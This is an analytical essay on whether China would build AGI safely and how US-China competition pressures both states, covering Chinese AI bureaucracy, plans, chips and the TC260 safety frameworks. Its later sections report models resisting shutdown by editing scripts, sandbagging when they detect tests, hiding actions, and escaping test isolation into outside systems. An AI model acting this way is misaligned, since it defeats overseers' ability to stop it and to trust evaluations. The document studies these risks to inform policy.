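# Would China build AGI safely, and could competition for national power push any state to build it unsafely?

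## What is being asked, and why does it matter?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Companies in the United States and China make most of the world's leading AI systems, and some of the people closest to the work fear that a later system could escape human control. The questions are whether China would build AGI safely, and whether competition for national power could push any state, including the United States, to build it unsafely even though its leaders would rather not.

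American politicians already act on the answer to both questions that if the United States slows down, China will build AGI first, and less safely. In September 2026 President Trump gave China as his reason for not slowing AI development over safety fears, according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026). That same week Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to "pace the frontier", but said the United States can slow down only to the extent that China does not catch up. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quoted earlier appeals to the race by senators of both parties and by lobbyists who wanted a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

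Beijing makes the same argument about Washington. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that before Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, an account linked to Chinese state media wrote that serious talks must wait until Washington shows that its safety rules bind its own companies. Meanwhile, the developers complain that none of them can safely slow down alone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes their choice as one between falling behind and losing control.

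### The vocabulary

The first system to reach AGI would presumably be a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. It differs from misuse, where the system does what a criminal or a soldier tells it to do. Engineers try to prevent loss of control through alignment, which means making a system pursue what its developers intend. Alignment in this sense does not guarantee good behaviour, since a perfectly aligned system controlled by a cruel government would help it do cruel things. Engineers also run safety evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies and whether its safeguards hold.

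Superintelligence is a stage beyond AGI, at which AI is far more capable than people at nearly everything. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a system a thousand times smarter than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Since September 2026 the US government has also used "superintelligence", or "SI", for AI in general, so the word may have this broader meaning in American sources.

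Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* defines an open-weight model as one whose developer releases the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, for others to download, modify and deploy. Most American frontier models are closed, while Chinese companies have favored open ones. Releasing weights affects safety because the developer cannot recall them afterward, and users can train the safeguards away.

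### What the argument assumes

The prediction that China will build AGI first, and less safely, is a reason to hurry only if China is trying to build AGI, would take less care than its rivals, and would therefore make it too risky for a careful state to wait. People tend to accept or reject these claims together, but any one of them could be false while the others are true.

Jamestown Foundation (2025) argued that China is trying to build AGI, citing local programmes in Beijing and several provinces that began to include AGI in 2020, and the national "AI+" plan of August 2025, which tied AGI-linked targets to the country's modernisation. Associated Press instead described American companies as using computing power to pursue the frontier and China as seeking wide adoption of cheaper models. The two accounts are compatible, since Jamestown Foundation describes frontier research and spread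 through the economy as two main parts of one policy. How worried one should be depends on how much weight the Chinese government gives to frontier research.

Even if China tries to build AGI, it may not succeed. DMMF, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, reported hearing "If we don't build AGI, then China will" in nearly every discussion of a pause, and never seeing anyone seriously challenge it. DMMF doubted that China would build AGI if Western laboratories stopped, because it has trouble obtaining chips and because powerful AI might threaten the ruling party.

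The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet, data and AI, runs a system of mandatory registration and testing before release, as Sheehan describes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*. Trump was therefore wrong when he told CBS in November 2026 that "China has no guardrails", as quoted in Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. A better argument that China would take less care is that, for most of their history, the CAC's tests have checked for politically forbidden content, which has little to do with loss of control.

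"Less safely" also covers two different fears. One is that Chinese AGI will work as intended and serve authoritarian ends. Amodei has long warned that authoritarian control of advanced AI could enable mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Some people add that AGI or superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, and that a Chinese lead of this kind would make the world more authoritarian. The LessWrong essay *China won't win the AI race* sets out this reasoning and calls the idea of such an advantage badly underexamined. The other fear is that developers will lose control of AGI, a disaster that would not spare the country whose laboratory caused it. People who mainly fear a Chinese victory have a reason to hurry even if Chinese engineers are scrupulous, while those who mainly fear loss of control should worry about carelessness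 in every leading laboratory, including the American ones, which are ahead.

That leaves the claim that a careful state cannot wait. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, defended it on Fox News by saying that China has "already rejected" slowing down and that the United States could not verify a promise anyway. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?*, likewise saw no sign in July that Beijing wanted to slow. But China may not be able to go as fast as it wants without America in front. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese laboratories six or seven months behind and estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if they could not learn from American models and methods. If so, a slower America would leave them less to copy. ChinaTalk concedes that the evidence for its estimate is scarce, but it is enough to show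 that whether China would overtake America depends on the size of the gap and how much China learns from American work. It also shows that DMMF's doubt still partly holds, even though Chinese models have advanced a good deal.

### What a state wants, what it can do, and what rivalry makes it do

Much of the disagreement over China's intentions comes from assuming that what a state wants predicts what it will do. A government may want safe AI but lack the means to build it. It may also want safe AI and be able to build it, but still cut corners on safety because it fears a rival will not wait.

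Trump, for example, told CBS in the same November interview that he did not "mind guardrails", but that he would not accept regulations that put the country in "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. If one takes the remark at face value, the United States prefers some safeguards, but its policy under competition is to give them up when keeping them would mean losing the lead. The preference may be weak, since in September he had called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. Leaders of any country could reason in the same way, including Chinese leaders who sincerely dread losing control of AI.

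Neither government is well equipped to ensure that AGI is built safely, even if it wants to. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. The people who know how to test frontier models mostly lack the power to stop a release, while the agencies with that power lack the skill to test. Washington's main testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, depends on voluntary agreements with companies. China's nearest counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing institutes. Several of its members test models, but the association itself does not.

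### One word for safety and security

Chinese uses a single word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". The sentence "Developers must guarantee the *anquan* of AI" can therefore be correctly read in at least three ways. An engineer could read it as an order to prevent accidents, up to and including loss of control. A censor could read it as an order to keep forbidden political content out of a chatbot's answers. An intelligence officer might read it as an order to stop foreign powers from using AI against China.

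Officials use the word in each of these ways. The CAC built its AI rules around what it calls "content security", which in practice means that AI must not disrupt existing controls on online speech. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, warned that people "with ulterior motives" could use AI against China's political and ideological security, singling out Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The accident-prevention sense appears in the work of TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, which writes AI standards and frameworks under CAC guidance. But the English translation of its *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* makes the intended sense less clear, because it has "safety" in the title and opens its principles with a commitment to "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security".

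Critics conclude that Chinese "AI safety" is mostly about protecting the regime. Open Forum's *'AI safety' also means protection from authoritarian abuse* argues that Beijing's definition puts regime security above human wellbeing, and China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) judges key parts of the official view "fundamentally unsafe" by the standards of freer societies. This criticism fits the CAC's early rules well, but fits recent work less well. Sheehan reports that over roughly two years the CAC and the bodies under it have broadened their focus to include psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents, and that TC260's second framework, of September 2025, gives a significant place to extreme risks such as loss of control. Readers therefore need to know which danger an author had in mind to interpret a translated sentence about Chinese "AI safety".

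American usage is also inconsistent. The United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and a June 2026 executive order has agencies assess frontier models mainly for cyber capabilities that matter to national security, rather than for general safety.

### Who decides in China

Sheehan's map of the bureaucracy, which he calls partly informed speculation, starts from the point that the Communist Party holds real power. The Party exercises it through direct reporting lines and through committees inside state bodies. The table draws on his account and Asia Society's.

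| Body | Part in AI policy |
|---|---|
| Party leadership | Xi and the Politburo Standing Committee set direction, partly through Party commissions. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, chairs the commission for cyberspace; Ding Xuexiang chairs the one for science and technology. |
| State Council | China's cabinet. It issued the national AI plan of 2017 and the AI+ plan of 2025. |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy, leads the AI+ plan and apparently coordinates AI policy across ministries. |
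| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Funds research and advises the leadership on where the science is going. |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Promotes industrial uses of AI and oversees industry standards. |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Represents China in talks on AI. |
| Ministry of State Security | Gathers intelligence and takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities. |
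| CAC | Writes and enforces most binding AI rules; registers models. |
| TC260 | Writes technical standards and risk frameworks under the CAC. |
| Local governments | Run their own AI programmes, some of which name AGI as a goal. |
| Companies | Build and release most of the leading models. |
| Military | Tracks commercial advances and connects them to military users through its own science and technology commission. |

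The CAC is both a state regulator and a Party office. It issues regulations under its state name but signs some policies, such as MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, as the office of the Party's cyberspace commission. Its head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. Warnings sent through the CAC can therefore reach top leaders quickly, but they go through people whose main job is controlling information.

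The NDRC pushes policy in a different direction. Sheehan traces its unannounced coordinating role to the release of ChatGPT, which showed the leadership how far China trailed and led it to reconsider the balance between controlling technology companies and encouraging them. Central plans work by mobilising others. Carnegie Endowment (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy, describes how the 2017 plan drew in ministries, research institutes, local governments and private firms. A city that funds an AGI institute may be following Beijing's wishes or competing with other cities for talent and money, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which.

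Foreigners mostly meet Chinese diplomats, who have the least say in AI policy. Asia Society notes that the Ministry of Foreign Affairs lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct regulators, planners or the military.

### Which evidence counts

Observed conduct is the best evidence of a state's intentions, followed by binding rules, guidance and then speeches. The ranking reflects how much an insincere government would have to give up for each, which for a speech is almost nothing. One reply to DMMF argued that China's leaders could profess restraint without sacrificing anything because they had nothing significant to deploy. Joint declarations call for the same caution. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks includes that agreement.

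Guidance takes more work to produce and may reveal how officials think. Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls TC260 China's most influential AI standards body. The third edition of its framework, dated 14 September 2026 in zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*, suggests sustained interest. But companies can ignore guidance, and CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* finds it unclear how far Chinese developers will heed the safety guidelines as they rush to release new models. America's June 2026 order also belongs at this level, since it only encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release.

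China's binding AI rules are mainly measures that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and other authorities issue for particular technologies, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. Scholars have also drafted comprehensive AI laws, some of which treat advanced systems more strictly, but these drafts are the scholars' opinions and have no legal effect.

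Conduct is the strongest evidence and the hardest to interpret. ChinaTalk cites evidence that Chinese laboratories tend to rush models out, while Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable ones in-house for months. That could reflect a difference in caution, or it could be because a follower needs customers, while a leader can profit from a model before selling it. Restraint is most informative when it visibly put the developer at a disadvantage, such as when a delayed release let a competitor gain ground. A laboratory or state that trails the frontier has had fewer chances to show such restraint.

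## Is China trying to build AGI?

China's leading AI companies say they are trying to build AGI. The Chinese government supports their research, but its most specific goals concern how many people and businesses use AI. Analysts disagree about whether that support amounts to a state effort to build AGI, and some of the disagreement is about how to translate one phrase in the current five-year plan.

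### What the government has asked for

In the AI+ plan, dated 21 August 2025, the State Council (2025) told ministries and local governments to integrate AI broadly and deeply into the economy and society. According to SESEC, a European standards project in China, one of the plan's main targets is for new AI applications, such as smart devices and agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Another is for China to have an "intelligent economy and society" by 2035. The Jamestown Foundation described the plan's targets as linked to AGI, but the two percentages measure adoption, and China could meet both with systems well short of AGI.

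The plan would still help a laboratory that wanted to build AGI. It calls for research along several technical paths and for more data, computing power and talent. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy*, the plan also promises more financial support, with a prominent role for state capital. Xi had set similar priorities in April 2025, when he told a Politburo study session that China should become self-reliant in AI and direct its work toward applications.

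The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the national legislature adopted in March 2026, is more explicit about research. One clause encourages innovation in several kinds of AI and calls for exploring paths to develop *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) translates the phrase as AGI and calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention it. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) notes that the plan is also the first five-year plan since the current kind of AI became popular and since Washington and its partners restricted chip sales to China.

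In the LessWrong discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, one participant disputed this translation, replying that "general-purpose AI" is better and that the phrase has been in Chinese AI plans since 2017. General-purpose AI is a much lower bar than AGI because it only has to handle many kinds of task, which today's chatbots already do. Another participant noted that the phrase takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document.

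The best reply in the same discussion was that a five-year plan matters more than the earlier documents because officials' promotions usually depend on its priorities. But Alvin Wang Graylin, who reported for Asia Society from the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, found that regional leaders are accountable for jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. A mayor could count an AGI laboratory as innovation, but would have at least as good a reason to fund a robot factory.

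CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) notes that the plan also puts AI first among "frontier technologies", ahead of quantum computing and fusion energy. That ranking shows how much Beijing values AI, but it is little evidence of whether Beijing is trying to build AGI, because the planners have many other uses in mind. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, expects heavy investment in robots and brain-computer interfaces, and Janes, a defence publisher, reports that the plan emphasises AI and autonomous systems for the armed forces. The contents page of EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* shows that the plan turns to industry and the "real economy" after its introductory chapters.

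Together, these documents suggest that Beijing wants research on more general AI to continue, but they do not show that it has made AGI a national target the way it has with AI adoption.

### What the companies want

Chinese laboratories tend to define AGI in practical terms. Graylin reports in Asia Society that they mean AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. Pursuing AGI is therefore less different from spreading AI through the economy than it sounds. A government that wants AI in every factory and office would want a system that could do human work, whether or not it cared about AGI.

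DeepSeek, whose cheap open models unsettled American investors, has been among the companies most direct about aiming for AGI. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that AGI was the company's goal. Asia Society reports that DeepSeek is now working on models that handle images and sound as well as text, because it thinks AGI will require them. DeepSeek has no conventional business model, so it can focus more on research than a company that must please customers every quarter.

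Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. Earlier that year, the company had promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, or about 53 billion dollars, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Not all of that is for AGI, since the same data centres serve ordinary cloud customers. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, set up a research programme called Seed Edge in early 2025 for long-term work on AGI.

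Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, hosted a summit called AGI-Next with Tsinghua University in January 2026. The speakers included Zhipu's founder, the chief executive of Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models), and senior researchers from Alibaba and Tencent. The translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) suggests that they spent much of the day on more immediate problems than AGI. Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, said that American businesses are more willing to pay for AI, which makes it hard to build products only for companies in China.

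The largest firms also spend heavily to win ordinary users. CNAS describes an "adoption war" over the 2026 Lunar New Year, when Tencent, ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu promoted their chatbots through cash giveaways, shopping services and the national television gala. Tencent's chatbot passed 50 million daily users during the holiday.

Some Chinese executives reject the American goal of building AGI. In November 2025 Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, contrasted an American pursuit of AGI and superintelligence with a Chinese focus on getting things done in mines, cement plants and public services (Geopolitechs, *Huawei boss Ren Zhengfei's Latest Remarks on AGI, Quantum, Talent, Compute*). His account of the Chinese focus fits many of Huawei's customers well, but it is hard to apply to DeepSeek or Alibaba.

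### The case that Beijing is not racing

In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi put openness at the centre of China's AI strategy. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at the research programme MATS, argues in a piece for Asia Society that he implicitly rejected an arms race in which a lead of a few months is decisive. Her argument is somewhat persuasive, because a government that thought such a lead was decisive would have little reason to let its companies publish their best models for rivals to study.

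Chinese state media express a similar view. HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜中國AI的開放邏輯* (2026) reprints a commentary from a social-media outlet of the state broadcaster CCTV. Its writer accepts that the industry is moving faster toward AGI, but doubts that more computing power and larger models will bring growth to all countries. Moonshot had released its Kimi K3 model just before the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, and the writer had expected everyone to be talking about it, but the exhibitors were more interested in their own applications.

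Arcesati, an analyst at the German think tank MERICS, also sees self-reliance and the spread of AI as the core of the five-year plan. But she writes that Beijing considers AI unlike any other general-purpose technology. China could therefore be betting heavily on AI without racing to AGI.

Loke's evidence is limited because one would also expect openness from a country that is behind. Graylin reports that Chinese laboratories earn little from text-based AI at home and increasingly depend on foreign customers, whom open models help attract. Openness may also not last. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to China's most capable models, including unreleased ones. But laboratory leaders told Graylin that nobody in government had pressed them to close their models. He suggests in Asia Society that they may not have heard about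 the proposal yet, that officials may disagree, or that the proposal may be narrower than it sounds.

### The case that Beijing is pursuing AGI through companies

On the other reading, Beijing can fund, steer and if necessary command the companies that have AGI projects, so it does not need one of its own. The Jamestown Foundation sees support for this in local programmes that name AGI as a goal. CNAS, a Washington think tank, argues that the Communist Party erases the boundaries between the state, the military and private business, and treats AI as an instrument of political control, economic dominance and great-power rivalry. If that is right, Beijing could take over whatever DeepSeek or Alibaba built.

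The state already has several ways to influence the laboratories. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, and Graylin writes that its valuation depends on the expectation that the state will underwrite its success. Central and local governments are seeking shares in other start-ups, though companies that hope to expand abroad often resist because state ownership is a liability there. Paul Triolo, another contributor to Asia Society, expects the government to help decide which chip designers get the new advanced production lines at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. While chips are scarce, that role would give the government power over what the laboratories can build.

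All this is better evidence that Beijing could direct an AGI effort than that it is directing one. CNAS does not settle the question, because it focuses on what Chinese models can already do for hackers, censors and soldiers, and it criticizes the "AI race" framing for distracting from those abilities. But the lack of a government project does not show that China is out of the race. The United States also leaves AGI mostly to private companies, and few people would deny that it is racing.

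The most plausible account is that the Chinese government is backing frontier research as one part of a broad AI policy and letting companies pursue AGI within it. Whether this or a state race is under way matters less to the risk of losing control than the debate implies, because an AGI that escaped from a private laboratory would be just as dangerous if the government had only wanted AI for industry. The government's aim matters mainly before an escape, because a government that had staked its power on reaching AGI would be slower to stop a company that was getting close.

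### How far behind are Chinese companies?

Chinese companies have much less computing power than their American competitors. Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, told the AGI-Next summit that the United States may have ten to a hundred times as much, according to ChinaTalk's translation. This is a rough estimate.

China's own chips are also weaker. Practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's are roughly two generations behind the leading international ones, and one rated them below Nvidia's H100, from 2022. Chinese labs therefore still train their best models largely on Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class chips, which they access through partners outside China. Triolo mentions allegations that Moonshot has used Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia. But he notes that Zhipu has trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei hardware, so training on Chinese chips is possible. Asia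 Society adds that adapting models to Chinese chips takes up engineers' time.

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting very large numbers of them. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD links up to 8,192 processors so that they work as one computer, and the company is testing a cluster of 256,000. Huawei's *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026) gives 100,000 processors as the usual minimum for training the best models. In a cluster that size built from ordinary servers, according to Huawei, communication between machines takes up more than 40 percent of the training time, and the SuperPoD is supposed to reduce that loss. These figures come from Huawei, which sells the system. A Huawei cluster is also less powerful than one with the same number of Nvidia's latest processors.

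It is also unclear how soon Chinese laboratories will get the new machines. Huawei claims in the same document that the Atlas 950 is already in large-scale commercial use. But Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, told journalists that day that the training version was still being tested and that large-scale supply would begin at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to Huawei's (2026) summary, he said the company could not make enough to meet demand even within China. The next training chip is due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*.

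Catching up fully would take longer. Graylin cites congressional projections that in 2028 China will be able to make a chip equivalent to Nvidia's H200, an improved H100. His Chinese contacts thought China was about five years away from making usable EUV machines, which print the finest circuits on chips.

The gap between Chinese and American models is much smaller than the gap in computing power. The most useful single figure is ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese models are six or seven months behind. In an example from CNAS that fits this estimate, Zhipu's GLM-5, released in February 2026, scored just behind OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on popular coding tests. Such comparisons cover only released models, so they miss any that American companies have kept in-house.

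Chinese companies stay within months of the leaders with perhaps a tenth of the computing power. Yao's explanation at AGI-Next was that Chinese teams are very good at reproducing what others have shown to be possible. Once a method works, they can usually figure it out within months and often run it more efficiently. CNAS adds that they train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice known as distillation. Neither method would put China ahead. In ChinaTalk's translation, Yao said that China still has too few people willing to bet on unproven ideas, and he had more doubts about its ability to lead a new approach than to follow one.

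The chip shortage makes Beijing's intentions harder to judge. A government that wanted AGI above all but couldn't get the computing power might also concentrate on applications and praise openness. If Huawei delivers the chips it has promised, Beijing's actions in 2027 and 2028 will be better evidence of its intentions than what it has done so far.

### Eric Xu's case for going faster

In September 2026, in the week after Amodei called for pacing frontier AI development, a journalist asked Xu what Huawei thought of American calls to slow down. According to Huawei's summary, Xu said that Chinese models are mostly open, so their progress is fairly visible, while American companies have more computing power and perhaps only they know how advanced their models are. He thought people in China might therefore feel the risks of AI less strongly. He concluded that Chinese developers needed to speed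 up until they too could feel the risks, and then they might come to share the Americans' view. He added that development and risk management must be balanced, and that the minimum was to ensure "AI for good, not AI for evil".

Xu is slightly more tentative in the Reuters report carried by The Standard, *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*, which has him saying that Chinese developers "may need to" speed up. In both versions he takes the American warnings as sincere, but many in China do not. *L'IA chinoise n'est pas assez performante pour détecter les risques*, by Hall, Pan and Baptista, describes Chinese researchers and state media arguing that a slowdown would help American companies keep their lead.

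Xu's premise is reasonable. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab made the same point to the Wall Street Journal, saying that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous things because their work is closer to the frontier (reported in Stan 2026, *'Speed up their pace'*).

Xu's conclusion is much weaker. Chinese engineers can learn from what American companies publish about their own accidents without building an equally dangerous system. If the risk is loss of control, waiting to experience it is a bad plan, because the first unmistakable experience could be irreversible. Xu also did not say that Chinese developers should slow down once they felt the risks, only that they might feel as the Americans do. The Americans already feel those risks and are still asking for someone to slow the race.

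Huawei would profit from a faster race because it is the main domestic supplier of the machines Chinese companies would use to compete. Xu was speaking for his company, and his answer is not evidence that the state has decided to pursue AGI. But his answer is close to the government's general approach as The Standard describes it, which is to treat advanced AI as powerful but manageable and to deploy it quickly while writing the safeguards.

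### What would show a change of aim?

The clearest sign would be a central project with its own leadership and budget, especially if it took the best researchers from competing companies. At present, the work is spread across those companies. Liao Heng, chief scientist at Huawei's chip-design arm, expects six or seven Chinese laboratories to train models of 10 to 40 trillion parameters over the next two years, compared with about 5 trillion for today's largest. He gave this forecast in the session that Huawei summarised, to explain why laboratories would need clusters of about 200,000 processors. If only one or two laboratories are training at that scale in two years, and officials chose them, Beijing will have changed its approach.

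Pooled computing power would be the easiest change to notice, because large clusters need buildings and electricity, but its significance would depend on how the cluster was used. Writing for Asia Society, Triolo expects the first users of the Atlas 950 to be Huawei, state-backed cloud companies, telecom operators and other state firms, along with laboratories that need entirely Chinese equipment. A shared cluster that rented capacity to hospitals and factories would continue AI+. Reserving most of the country's best chips for one training run, while Chinese businesses went short of them, would be hard to explain except as an attempt to reach the frontier of AI.

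Secrecy is a more ambiguous sign. Alibaba has kept some of its models closed, but laboratory leaders told Graylin this was a business decision. Limits on foreign access could also be meant to protect trade secrets or respond to American export controls. It would be stronger evidence if several leading laboratories stopped publishing both models and research at about the same time, on official orders, and kept their best systems from Chinese customers as well as foreign ones.

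A change could also appear in administrative documents before it appeared in a data centre. AI+ gives officials percentages and dates for adoption. If the government set similar targets for AI capabilities, or began assessing provincial leaders on them, officials would have an order where they now have only half a sentence about exploring paths.

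## What does the Chinese state say and require about AI escaping human control?

Chinese officials say openly that AI might escape human control, and Xi Jinping has said that it must not. But China's main binding rules on AI, which date from 2023, cover only services that the public can use. A company can therefore train a powerful model and use it in-house with almost no AI-specific duty to show that people could still stop it.

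### Three frameworks in three years

TC260, the standards committee under the CAC, has published a voluntary *AI Safety Governance Framework* every September since 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls the first edition a toolbox rather than hard law, and explains the yearly updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence while holding off on new binding rules. The frameworks still matter because, as Carnegie Endowment points out, they may preview technical standards and possibly regulations.

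The first edition of the framework came out on 9 September 2024. TC260 wrote it to put China's Global AI Governance Initiative into practice, according to the introduction in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). In it, China first set out an explicit scenario of AI escaping control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). TC260 wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI obtaining outside resources on its own, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, and so competing with people for control.

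In the September 2025 edition, TC260 added a possible cause for the scenario, a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, after which AI might gather resources, replicate itself and seek power. This matters because the danger may then arrive with little warning, and tests on today's models may not reveal it. The committee also added a principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to The Straits Times, an expert commentary on the CAC's website linked the principle to threats to human survival and to a possible "AI breaking loose" scenario.

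That edition also introduced five levels of risk, from "low" to "extremely serious". SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists three criteria for the level: where people use the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. A chatbot could therefore move to a higher level by becoming more capable, even if its use stayed the same.

TC260 released the third edition of its AI safety framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two bodies close to the CAC among the drafters, along with research institutes and companies. In the preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the drafters write that AI has already shown a "self-accelerating trend", in which models learn and optimise on their own and recursively improve themselves. Recursive self-improvement means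 that AI helps to build better AI, which can then help to build the next AI faster. The drafters ask whether people will still be able to foresee and control the speed and direction of progress, and call for "attention and vigilance".

The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) summarises this as a warning that the trend could exceed human control. The Chinese text is slightly more careful, since TC260 states the acceleration as a fact but leaves open whether humans will lose control.

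Unlike the 2024 scenario, the third edition also gives examples of models already misbehaving. In a box on "unintended autonomous behaviour", TC260 cites industry reports that some models, after users told them to shut down, edited or disabled the shutdown script and continued the task. Some detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done, to get a more favourable result. Others, to raise their scores, used flaws in the test environment to break out of isolation and into real systems outside. TC260 names no companies, but the last description fits the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

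TC260 also warns that an agent pursuing a legitimate goal might break the rules, form an intention to attack on its own, and carry out the attack. In a serious case, many systems could fail without warning. Nobody would have ordered the attack, so it would count as loss of control rather than misuse.

TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes AI systems harder to control and interrupt, and safety evaluations harder to trust. If a model can recognise a test and behave differently during it, passing the test is weak evidence that the model is safe. This is a particular problem for China, whose approach to AI depends heavily on testing.

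The framework sorts risks into three types: inherent risks, which come from flaws in the technology; application risks, which come from its use; and derivative risks, which are its wider effects on society. Refusing shutdown and deceiving testers count as inherent risks, as do made-up answers. AI escaping human control entirely counts as a derivative risk, alongside damage to culture and the environment. This arrangement helps make clear who is responsible for a flaw in a model and can be told to fix it. But an engineer could treat each refusal to shut down as one more bug, and miss that several such bugs together would amount to an escape.

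The Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), blurs the same boundary. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of it for AI in Chinese writing, and distinguished two senses: a machine fails to work according to its rules or to people's wishes, or people lose the ability to manage it. A delivery robot that wanders off its route is *shikong* in the first sense, and an AI that nobody can switch off is *shikong* in both. An official who promises to prevent *shikong* may therefore mean only malfunctions like the robot's.

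### What it means to put innovation first

In its principles for the third framework, TC260 makes promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务). In the same sentence, it gives development and safety equal weight and makes preventing risk the "starting point" and end point of its work. These principles conflict when a safety measure would slow development. TC260 used the same formula in 2024, and the Party has long described development in general as its first priority, so the wording is not a response to recent American calls for a slowdown.

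China most likely treats development as the goal and safety as a limit on how to pursue it. TC260 says that controlling risks promptly will better support innovation, and it wants regulatory "sandboxes", where companies can try new products under supervision with some room for error. It also tells officials to hold a safety "bottom line" and to act promptly on risks to the public, national security and "human survival and development".

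A limit of this kind works only if it is specific enough to stop somebody. An official who wanted to halt a training run would have to argue that it endangered the country or humanity, probably before there was proof. A colleague who wanted it to continue could quote the first priority. The ordering puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to slow down, though it does not show that China would ignore a clear danger. Trump's position that guardrails are fine unless they make America lose its lead puts the burden on the same people.

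TC260 is also cautious in its commitments on catastrophic risks, promising to "actively study" common norms for dealing with them. That wording leaves China free to join an international agreement or to keep studying. But TC260 would have had no reason to mention these risks if it thought they were an American fantasy.

The list of dangers is broad, which makes it harder to tell how much the drafters worry about loss of control. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary, notes that the list includes ideological security, "cognitive warfare", the loss of cultural diversity and limits on carbon emissions. TC260 also counts foreign export controls among the inherent safety risks of AI, because they could cut off supplies of chips and software. A company could work hard on many of these problems without checking whether its model would resist being switched off.

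### How high the concern reaches

Xi said at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control" and that the authorities should pay close attention to its intrinsic and derivative risks, The Straits Times reported. It was his first time attending the conference, according to *AI Safety in China* (2026), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore.

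Xi's terms "intrinsic" and "derivative" match two of TC260's three categories of risk, and the committee's third framework, published two months after his speech, contains a sentence about human control almost identical to his. OhmyNews traces the "derivative" category to the 2025 edition, so the term was in use before Xi used it. His speechwriters probably drew on the technical bureaucracy's work, which suggests that its worries about AI reach the top leadership.

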